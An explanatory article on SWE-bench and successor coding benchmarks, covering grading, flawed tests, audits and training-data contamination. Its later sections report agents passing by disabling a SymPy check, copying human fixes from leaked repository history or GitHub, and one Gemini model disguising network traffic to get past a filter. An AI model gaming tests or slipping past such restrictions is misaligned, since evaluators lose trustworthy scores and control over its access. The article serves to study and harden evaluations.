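# SWE-bench and coding agent benchmarks: what long coding tasks measure, and what they leave out about geometry

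## How does a SWE-bench task work?

SWE-bench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, for AI systems that write software. Each problem comes from the history of a real open-source program, where someone reported a fault or asked for a feature and a programmer wrote the change that dealt with it. The benchmark gives an AI system the code as it was before that change and grades the system's attempt automatically by running tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues presented the first version in *SWE-bench* (October 2023), when most coding tests for language models were still self-contained puzzles with answers a few lines long. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, followed in 2024, and scores on it became a standard part of new model announcements.

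### The parts of a task

Programmers keep source files in a repository, a folder that also holds a record of every past change. Each recorded change is a commit, and anyone with the repository can restore all the files to their state at any commit. Users and developers report bugs or request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review before accepting. The change is written as a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

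Careful maintainers also want proof that a change works, so a pull request often contains new unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of the program on a known input and checks the result. SWE-bench depends on these tests and splits an old pull request by file name, so that changes to test files become the hidden tests and all other changes become the reference patch, sometimes called the gold patch.

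The system under test receives only the repository in its old state and the text of the issue. That text includes comments on the issue only if they were posted before the programmer's first commit, because later ones might give away the solution.

The hidden tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, so they check that the fault is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, so they check that the fix hasn't broken something else. Jimenez and colleagues count an average of 9.1 fail-to-pass tests per task, though 60% of tasks have only one. They also count a median of 51 tests for existing behaviour.

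A language model by itself only produces text, so a program called a harness gives it tools, runs its commands and feeds back the results. A model that works in a loop with a harness is called an agent. One very simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, offers a single tool, the command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits its work.

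### One evaluation, step by step

With a present-day agent, an evaluation runs as follows.

1. The evaluation software restores the repository to the commit just before the human fix. It does so inside a container, an isolated environment with the versions of Python and other packages that the old code needs.
2. The harness shows the agent the issue and gives it access to the files. It does not show the hidden tests or the reference patch.
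3. The agent searches the code, edits files and runs programs. It can write tests of its own and try to reproduce the fault. When it finishes, the harness saves the agent's changes as a patch.
4. The grading software takes a clean copy of the old repository, installs the program, adds the hidden tests and applies the agent's patch.
5. The grading software runs the tests and reads from the log which ones passed.

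A patch can fail at step 4 before any test runs, for instance because its line numbers don't match the file. The original grading software then tries to fix the patch's formatting and applies it again. If that fails too, the task scores zero. A test missing from the log counts as failed.

The scoring rule has no middle ground. Write F for the set of fail-to-pass tests of a task and P for its pass-to-pass tests. The task's score r is then

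r = 1 if the patch applies and every test in F and every test in P passes; otherwise r = 0.

The resolve rate is the mean of these scores over all N tasks:

resolve rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N.

Each task gets one attempt unless stated otherwise. On a set of 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. An agent that passes 120 of a task's 121 tests scores zero on it, the same as an agent that submits nothing. The full results are therefore a grid of ones and zeros. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page has one with 67,000 entries, for 134 agents on 500 tasks.

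*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a newer benchmark of 100 tasks, uses weighted criteria to award partial credit and adds a few must-pass conditions for faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change. SWE-bench's rule is cruder but has a practical justification, because a project usually cannot accept a repair that breaks even one existing function.

### A worked example: django-11099

Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites. One of its features checks the usernames people choose when they sign up. The task django__django-11099 is to fix a small bug in that check, and it is about as simple as SWE-bench tasks get.

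Django compared each username with this pattern:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The pattern is a regular expression, a description of which strings are acceptable. The `^` and `$` stand for the start and end of the string. The square brackets list the permitted characters, with `\w` covering letters, digits and the underscore, followed by four punctuation marks. The `+` after the brackets means "one or more of these". So `alice` and `alice.b@work` are valid names, but `alice b` is not, because it contains a space.

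The bug comes from the last character, `$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a string, but it also matches just before a newline (the invisible character that ends a line of text) if that newline comes last. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported to the Django project that the check therefore accepts a username ending in a newline. Django had earlier fixed a security hole with the same cause in its e-mail check, where a stray newline could let an attacker add header lines to a message.

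The reference patch, which appears in full in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaces `$` with `\Z`, a symbol that matches only at the true end of the string. It makes this replacement twice in one file, because Django has one validator for plain ASCII usernames and another for usernames in any script. Four sample inputs show what changes and what does not (`\n` stands for the newline):

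| Input | Before the fix | After the fix | Kind of test it would make |
|---|---|---|---|
| `alice\n` | accepted, wrongly | rejected | fail-to-pass |
| `alice` | accepted | accepted | pass-to-pass |
| `alice b` | rejected | rejected | pass-to-pass |
| `\nalice` | rejected | rejected | pass-to-pass |

If an agent rewrites the validators to reject every username, a test on `alice\n` passes, but a test on `alice` now fails, and the task scores zero. An agent that repairs only the ASCII validator also scores zero if the hidden tests cover both validators.

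Grosse had suggested changing both ends of the pattern, to `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. During the review, a developer confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave alike the way Django compiles the pattern, and that a newline at the front is already rejected, so he put the `^` back. The two versions are equally good for a grader that runs the code. The main advantage of grading by tests is that an agent has to reproduce only the behaviour of the human programmer's code, not its text.

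Grosse's report also contains nearly the whole answer. It names the two validators, explains the quirk and includes a working pattern. Resolving this task shows little more than that an agent can find the right file and follow a clear suggestion. Most tasks require a larger change. The average reference patch in the 2023 dataset adds or removes 32.8 lines across 1.7 files, in a codebase of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines.

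### How the 2023 dataset came about

Jimenez and colleagues searched the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, reasoning that popular projects have better documentation and tests. They chose 12 repositories and collected all 93,139 of their pull requests. They kept as candidates the 11,407 that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed at least one test file.

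Next, the researchers installed the old version of the program for each candidate, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the human fix and ran them again. They threw out a candidate if the installation failed or if no test changed from fail to pass. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function or class that first appears in the fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

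| Repository | What the software does | Pull requests | Candidates | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django | websites | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| sympy | symbolic mathematics | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| sphinx | documentation | 4,931 | 645 | 187 |
| matplotlib | charts and plots | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| pytest | running tests | 5,147 | 750 | 119 |
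| xarray | labelled data arrays | 3,416 | 812 | 110 |
| astropy | astronomy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| pylint | checking code for errors | 3,848 | 787 | 57 |
| requests | web requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 |
| seaborn | statistical charts | 1,004 | 203 | 22 |
| flask | small websites | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| Total | | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

The final column matters because the resolve rate is a mean over tasks, not over repositories. Django therefore counts 77 times as much as Flask, and Django and SymPy together supply more than half the tasks, so an agent that is good with Django will score well on SWE-bench.

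In the first results, Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, did best, resolving 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. Each model received the issue and a few files from the repository and had to write a patch in one attempt, without working as an agent or running anything. BM25, a search method that ranks files by the words they share with the issue, selected the files. In almost half the tasks, with room for 27,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), it selected none of the files that the reference patch edits.

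Claude 2's score rose to 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had edited. When BM25 chose the files, the model's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22% as the limit rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 43% of its patches could be applied to the code. The 1.96% score therefore reflects poor search and malformed patches as well as a weak ability to repair programs, so it is not a fair baseline for later agents.

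Better harnesses closed much of this gap within a year. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the best scores as of early August 2024 as 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained. In the same post, GPT-4's score on Lite rises from 2.7% with an early retrieval-based harness to 28.3% with an agent system called CodeR.

### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

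By then OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, and it suspected that some tasks were impossible. Issue descriptions were sometimes too vague, some tests rejected correct solutions, and some environments did not install reliably. OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and hired 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks out of the 2,294.

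Three developers separately rated each task on two scales from 0 to 3, one for how underspecified the issue was and one for the extent to which the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any developer rated it 2 or higher on either scale. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other faults included, 68.3% of the tasks were discarded. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule probably removed some good tasks too, but accepted this in order to be more confident in the rest.

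That left roughly 540 tasks. The company kept as many as it could of the tasks rated at more than an hour, then drew the rest at random to reach 500. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer under 15 minutes and 45 would take more than an hour. These are estimates for an engineer who can work out the solution, not measured times.

The selection raised the score of GPT-4o, then a leading model, from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on Verified with the best harness OpenAI tried. Part of the gain came from Verified's larger share of short tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

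### Where the scores stand

The most recent top score is 97.00%, or 485 of the 500 tasks, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard dated 1 September 2026. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ran the models in the plain mini-SWE-agent harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro came second at 96.40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came third at 96.20%, four tasks behind first place. Claude Opus 5 took under ten minutes and cost $1.29 per task on average. It resolved 98% of the tasks in the shortest band and 90% of those rated at one to four hours. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are bunched near the maximum, and models released after that have no entry.

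A SWE-bench score measures a model and its harness together. In the table, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex, but the Codex runs cost about half as much per task, so the model may have done less work in them. The research institute Epoch AI overhauled its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, and reported in the change log of its *SWE-bench Verified* page that model performance improved significantly.

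Entries on the benchmark's official leaderboard are harder to compare, because some are simple agents and others are systems that make several attempts and review them. SWE-bench therefore also runs a separate "bash only" comparison, in which models again get only the command line. Developers' own figures agree well with those of Vals AI where both are available. R&D World, a trade magazine, lists Anthropic's reported scores as 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Opus 4.8, and Vals AI measured the same scores.

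OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, eighteen months after the benchmark's release, because it had found more tests that reject correct solutions and signs that models had memorised some of the answers. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats this reversal as the most visible case of a problem that researchers had pointed out for years. Anthropic still included SWE-bench Verified among the evaluations in its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.

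### State tracking and geometric understanding

A resolve rate measures how many programs an agent repairs. Whether it is also evidence of a wider ability depends on how that ability is defined, and two such abilities need definitions.

State tracking is keeping a correct account of a situation as a sequence of changes alters it. If the starting situation is s₀ and the changes are a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_T, the task is to know s_T, the situation after the last change. For example, a coin is under one of three cups, somebody swaps the cups ten times, and the player has to say where the coin is. The player has to work out the combined effect of the swaps as well as remember them. In software, a programmer who renames a function must use the new name from then on, and a test result from before an edit is no longer good evidence about the edited file. State tracking fails when someone acts on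 an outdated account, such as by using the old name or relying on the old test result.

Geometric understanding is the ability to perceive shapes and spatial relations, derive them from a description, and construct or transform them under constraints. For an L-shaped metal bracket, perceiving means seeing in a photograph which arm is longer and whether the hole goes all the way through. Deriving means working from words or numbers alone. If the arms are 60 and 40 millimetres long and meet at a right angle, for example, their tips are √(60² + 40²), or about 72, millimetres apart. Constructing means producing the bracket, perhaps by writing a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which is code that builds a three-dimensional part. The program might have to leave at least 5 millimetres of metal around the hole, and move the hole when the arm becomes narrower. A person can be good at one of these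 and poor at another. Many people would recognise the bracket without knowing how to calculate the distance between its tips, and a calculator program can compute that distance without being able to recognise a bracket.

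## How often do the tests misjudge a solution?

The programmer who wrote the hidden tests for a SWE-bench task was checking one particular change and had no reason to allow for others that would also have worked. Reusing those tests to grade other solutions can cause false rejections, where a correct solution fails, and false acceptances, where an incorrect one passes. Because false rejections lower scores and false acceptances raise them, a benchmark can have many of both and still produce believable scores.

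### Correct solutions that fail

The task pylint-4551 concerns a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user asked for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes on what type of value a variable holds. The programmer who added this feature wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and a test file imports it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent produces the right diagrams with a function called something else, Python stops with an import error before running any test in that file, and the task scores zero.

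In sympy-18199, the hidden tests check for fixes that the agent's bug report doesn't mention. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. With a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, for example, zero is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, but the function doesn't return it. The pull request fixed this bug and two other issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only the report about zero. OpenAI, which published both examples, found that models often fixed the reported bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

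Some mismatches between a task's instructions and its tests are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions call for a single space but the hidden test requires two. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django date field that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The tests require the repaired code to return exactly the text `0-0-0`, but the issue doesn't specify what to return. A fix that returns the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

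### Incorrect solutions that pass

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task in which the program has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables can hold only text, so the reference patch first converts the password to text. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. The paper reports 25 patches that pass without the conversion but would fail on a password stored as a number.

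Another example comes from SymPy's geometry code, where a `Point2D`, a point in the plane, must have real coordinates. A user reported that creating the point (1, 2) with SymPy's automatic evaluation off caused a crash with a message about imaginary coordinates. One agent disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This stopped the crash and the tests passed, but SymPy would then accept a point with the coordinate i, the square root of −1. The human fix repaired the check instead.

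Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found this patch in a study of three of the benchmark's earlier agents. They also found that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so an agent can break a function tested in another file and still pass. When they ran all of the projects' own tests, 7.8% of the previously passing patches failed.

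### How many tasks are flawed?

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. The tests enforced details of one implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, as in the pylint task, and checked functions that the description left out in 18.8%, as in the SymPy task. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

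The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not among all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and impossible tasks are bound to be common among those. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, makes the same point and notes that an estimate for the complete benchmark would need a representative sample. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit did not examine the 362 tasks outside its sample. Even so, 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier thought likely for the whole set.

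In February OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a successor with larger tasks in several programming languages. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers judged each task, forming an opinion before seeing the automated analysis.

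The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarises this as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both counts could be too low. The faults also include tests that check too little, which make a task easier to pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1%.

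Aggarwal and Hu checked every task in both benchmarks, using two AI models as judges. Each model was given the task description and the tests, and assessed whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. A task counted as flawed only if both models flagged it. On tasks that earlier reviews had classified, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. The method has been checked less on SWE-bench Pro, where there was no set of tasks known to be fair.

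| Audit | Tasks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks from Verified | 59.4% flawed |
| OpenAI, July 2026, agents and a researcher | 731 public Pro tasks, 286 of them in detail | 27.4% broken |
| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | the same | 34.1% broken |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | all 500 Verified tasks | 23% too strict |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | 731 public Pro tasks | 35% too strict |

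### From flawed tasks to wrong scores

A flawed task's tests can still grade most solutions correctly, so the number of flawed tasks doesn't measure how wrong a score is. That depends on how often the tests misjudge actual solutions. Datacurve, a startup, published such error rates for SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the company drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve itself gives rounded figures of 8% and 25%.

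Datacurve has a commercial interest in this result, because it released the figures to launch DeepSWE, its rival benchmark. The judge was a model, not a person. However, Datacurve published its data and the agents' full runs, so other researchers can check the work.

To see what such errors do to a score, let s be the share of an agent's solutions that are truly correct. Let r be the false rejection rate, the share of correct solutions that fail the tests, and let a be the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect solutions that pass. The solutions that pass are then the correct ones that escape rejection plus the incorrect ones that slip through:

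observed resolve rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

If the tests reject 24% of correct solutions (r = 0.24) and accept 8.5% of incorrect ones (a = 0.085), an agent that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.085 = 0.49, or 49%. An agent that is always right scores 76%.

| True success rate | Correct and passing | Incorrect and passing | Observed score | Share of failures that were correct |
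|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.2% | 6.8% | 22.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 45.6% | 3.4% | 49.0% | 28% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 0% | 76.0% | 100% |

The final column shows why complaints about unfair tests have grown as models have improved. Most of a weak agent's failures come from incorrect solutions, but the share caused by faulty tests rises as agents improve, reaching 100% for a perfect agent. Test errors also shrink the score differences between agents. Each additional 10 points of true success adds only 10 × (1 − r − a), or 6.75 points, to the score.

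These calculations follow VentureBeat's wording, in which 24% is a share of the correct solutions and 8.5% a share of the incorrect ones. But VentureBeat also reports that the tests misjudged about 32% of all the trials, which is impossible with those rates because an overall error rate must lie between the two. The total fits if both figures are shares of all trials, since they add up to 32.5%. In that case the rates in the formula are higher. If 60% of the solutions were truly correct, for instance, r would be 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.40 and a would be 0.085 / 0.4 = 0.21. The agent that is right 60% of the time would then score 44.5%, and a perfect agent would score 60%.

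### Why high scores are still possible

Real scores have exceeded these ceilings. OpenAI reports that the best result on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although it considers about 30% of the tasks broken. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so it passed at least 102 of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, and at least 67 of the 82 in which OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults. OpenAI had described those 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

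A flawed test rejects some correct solutions and accepts others. An agent can pass by making the same choice as the original programmer, and it can often guess details such as an error message or the order of a list from similar code nearby. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks whose tests required such details, though human reviewers had considered the tasks fair. Nearly all of the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard still passed them.

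Other hidden requirements are hard to guess, but a model may have seen them in training. The tests for django-14725 need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's output while working on the task mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, information that could only have come from training. Memorization may therefore explain some of the passes on flawed tasks, and OpenAI found signs of it in models from three companies.

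Guessing and memory don't always work, though. The top 30 agents, which are older than Claude Opus 5, passed on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might also be harder, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the tests were at fault. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed, which shows that weakening almost any test lets in some bad patches. The 61% is an upper limit on how many of the regraded patches were correct. If all the patches that passed the looser tests were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks.

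Weak tests raise scores by letting partial fixes pass. Yu and colleagues used a model to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, partly by creating wrong patches that passed the old tests and then writing tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.8%. The score of the leading agent at the time fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

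In the formula, a is the share of wrong patches that pass. The 19.8% figure is the share of passing patches that are wrong, so it can't be used for a. By the stronger tests, 37.8% of the leading agent's solutions were wrong, and 16.6% were wrong but had passed the old tests, which makes a about 0.44. This estimate assumes that the stronger tests are right and that the old ones never rejected a correct solution.

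Wang and colleagues estimate that weak tests raised their three agents' scores by about six percentage points, less than the average of 14.6 points for the 30 agents in SWE-ABS. They compared the agents' passing patches with the reference patches and found that 29.6% behaved differently on at least one test. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct. Wu and colleagues point out that the remaining 51 were too unclear to call. *UTBoost* (2025) found 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified that had wrongly counted as passing, some because of weak tests and some because the grading software parsed the test logs incorrectly.

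### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A patch can pass good tests and still be unwelcome. Maintainers, who have to work with the code afterwards, also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated files alone. To test how much this matters, the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

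The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them, so maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds. METR adjusted for this by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so that an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would still have been rejected. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests.

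Only some of these refusals show that the tests were wrong. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had falsely accepted them. Others worked but were badly written. METR does not conclude that agents cannot produce acceptable code, because each agent had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

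The same study has some evidence about false rejections. The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with the audits, but the sample is very small, and the agents were weaker than today's. Weaker agents' failures are more often real.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's standard into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which a change must meet to be accepted, and less serious points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution is scored on the weighted criteria it meets. In June 2026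 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

One task shows how demanding the criteria can be. The agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the same output. Users would see the same text, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer could reasonably object to that. The complaint about overly strict tests could also apply, since the instructions don't specify how to handle the remaining lines. Whether the failure is fair depends on whether the benchmark is supposed to measure working code or good judgement.

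### Better graders

The simplest way to avoid false rejections is to tell the agent every name and detail that the tests need. SWE-bench Pro partly does this. One of its prompts is 6,008 characters long and names about 39 functions, files and other pieces of code. But this changes the task, because the agent no longer has to make those design decisions itself.

Datacurve keeps its instructions short and has people write the tests for each new task. Epoch AI explains that these tests check what the program visibly does and don't depend on a particular implementation. In Datacurve's own audit, the tests accepted a wrong solution 0.3% of the time and rejected a correct one 1.1% of the time. Nobody else has confirmed those figures yet, and they come from the same model-based judging as the figures for SWE-bench Pro.

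Another approach is to write some of the tests after seeing the solution. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses a validation agent, which follows instructions from experts and writes tests to suit each submitted program. If one solution calls its main function `fetch_book` and another calls it `lookup`, the validation agent can test both. The request can then read like an ordinary message from a colleague. One example is 639 characters long and contains no names from the code. However, the model writing the tests may misunderstand the request in the same way as the model that wrote the solution. To reduce this risk, Snorkel AI gives the validation agent a detailed specification by an expert, which the solving agent never sees. Every solution must also pass a set of fixed tests.

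Senior SWE-Bench reports correctness and quality separately. GPT-5.4 passed all the tests in 41.1% of its runs, but in only 16.8% of runs did it also meet the quality standards, which include limits on unnecessary code. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed the tests slightly more often, at 44.2%, but met both requirements less often, at 14.7%, according to Snorkel AI.

FrontierCode also adapts its tests to the solution, by having a model change details such as function names in the tests before running them. To check the grader, each task's writer looks for a wrong solution that passes, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The writer then produces a correct solution that differs from the reference one, and loosens the criteria if it fails. Lu and colleagues say these measures reduce errors by 81% compared with rival benchmarks, but their post applies that figure to false acceptances in one place and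 to all errors in another.

Tests added to catch wrong solutions can also reject correct ones, so it is important to check for both kinds of error. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests they had added to SWE-bench Verified and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference patch. They had to revise or remove them. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair it. Two authors examined 50 repairs scored as failures by hand and found that 45 had left the bug in place, three were legitimate repairs and two were unclear.

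## How much of a score comes from having seen the answer?

The fix to Django's username check has been public for years, as have the fixes for all the other SWE-bench tasks, so an agent might pass a task without working out the solution. The fix may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The agent may also find a copy in the test environment or on the internet. Or the training data may have included release notes or newer versions of the code that show what the maintainers went on to build.

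An evaluator can clean up a test environment but can't remove what a finished model has learned. General knowledge of a project isn't obviously cheating, since an experienced Django developer has it too.

### OpenAI's probe

In February 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. It used GPT-5 to prompt them about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests. It could adapt its prompts after each reply and write the opening words of the tested model's answer. A judge model graded each reply from "none" to "strong" by how much new information about the task it contained. Because GPT-5's prompts could reveal the answer, a second judge checked them for hints in the cases graded "strong".

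Each of the three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks this happened on, so the probe shows that models from three companies were contaminated, but not how much this raised their scores.

The clearest published example is the username task. Given only the ID django__django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix with the right file, the right line numbers and `\Z` in both validators. Its version of the bug report was less exact: it included the pattern Django adopted, while Grosse's original report also suggested changing the start of the pattern.

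The other two examples are weaker than they look. In one, GPT-5.2 saw part of a sentence about a login check that should not query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the right condition in the right function, and OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch. But GPT-5.2 put the new check before the lines that look for the username under another field name, whereas the human programmer put it after them. GPT-5.2's version would therefore reject a login that supplies an e-mail address in that other field. In the other example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of Astropy code word for word. The fix deletes those lines, so they belong to the old version of the file, and the question had already described the change. Claude Opus 4.5 remembered Astropy's code closely, but not necessarily the fix.

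OpenAI had first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, which requires a way to stop a form from creating new database records. The task description doesn't request the `edit_only` parameter, but GPT-5.2 recalled it from around Django 4.1, noted that the code it was working on might be older, and added the parameter.

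That is knowledge of Django's release history, and GPT-5.2 still had to write the code. A developer who had used Django 4.1 could also have guessed the name. But a model without this knowledge could have written a working solution and still failed.

OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model produced a complete reference patch word for word.

### Copying during the test

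In some containers, the repository's history included commits made after the task's starting point. Some agents found the human fix there and copied it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leak was discovered first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-bench Pro.

Agents with internet access could also get the fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects. On SWE-bench Pro, one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of them. So it needed the copy for about a third of these tasks, and could solve the rest or reproduce a memorized fix.

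Evaluators have responded by removing the later commits and restricting the network. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and allows no network access. The Center for AI Safety, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, describes hiding the history and blocking five GitHub addresses. It warns that the official environments may still contain the leak and that stronger models may find other ways to cheat. Blocking a list of addresses leaves the rest of the internet open, so Dan and colleagues allow connections only to the model's own server. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the model, and the filter blocked it.

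DeepLearning.AI's *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices.

Scores can be very high even when a model can't look up the answer during the test. Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of 642 tasks in the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, which closes the network and removes the later commits. Memorized fixes could still have raised the score, because the fixes were public before the model's release.

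### Tasks that models are less likely to have seen

SWE-bench Pro was an early attempt to make contamination less likely. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from startups | private, with published scores |

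The open-source repositories all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this deters companies from training commercial models on the code. Outsiders can't check whether companies avoid such code, and the cases OpenAI found suggest that models were trained on at least some of it. The held-out tasks have a similar weakness, because only the selection of tasks is secret and the code itself is public.

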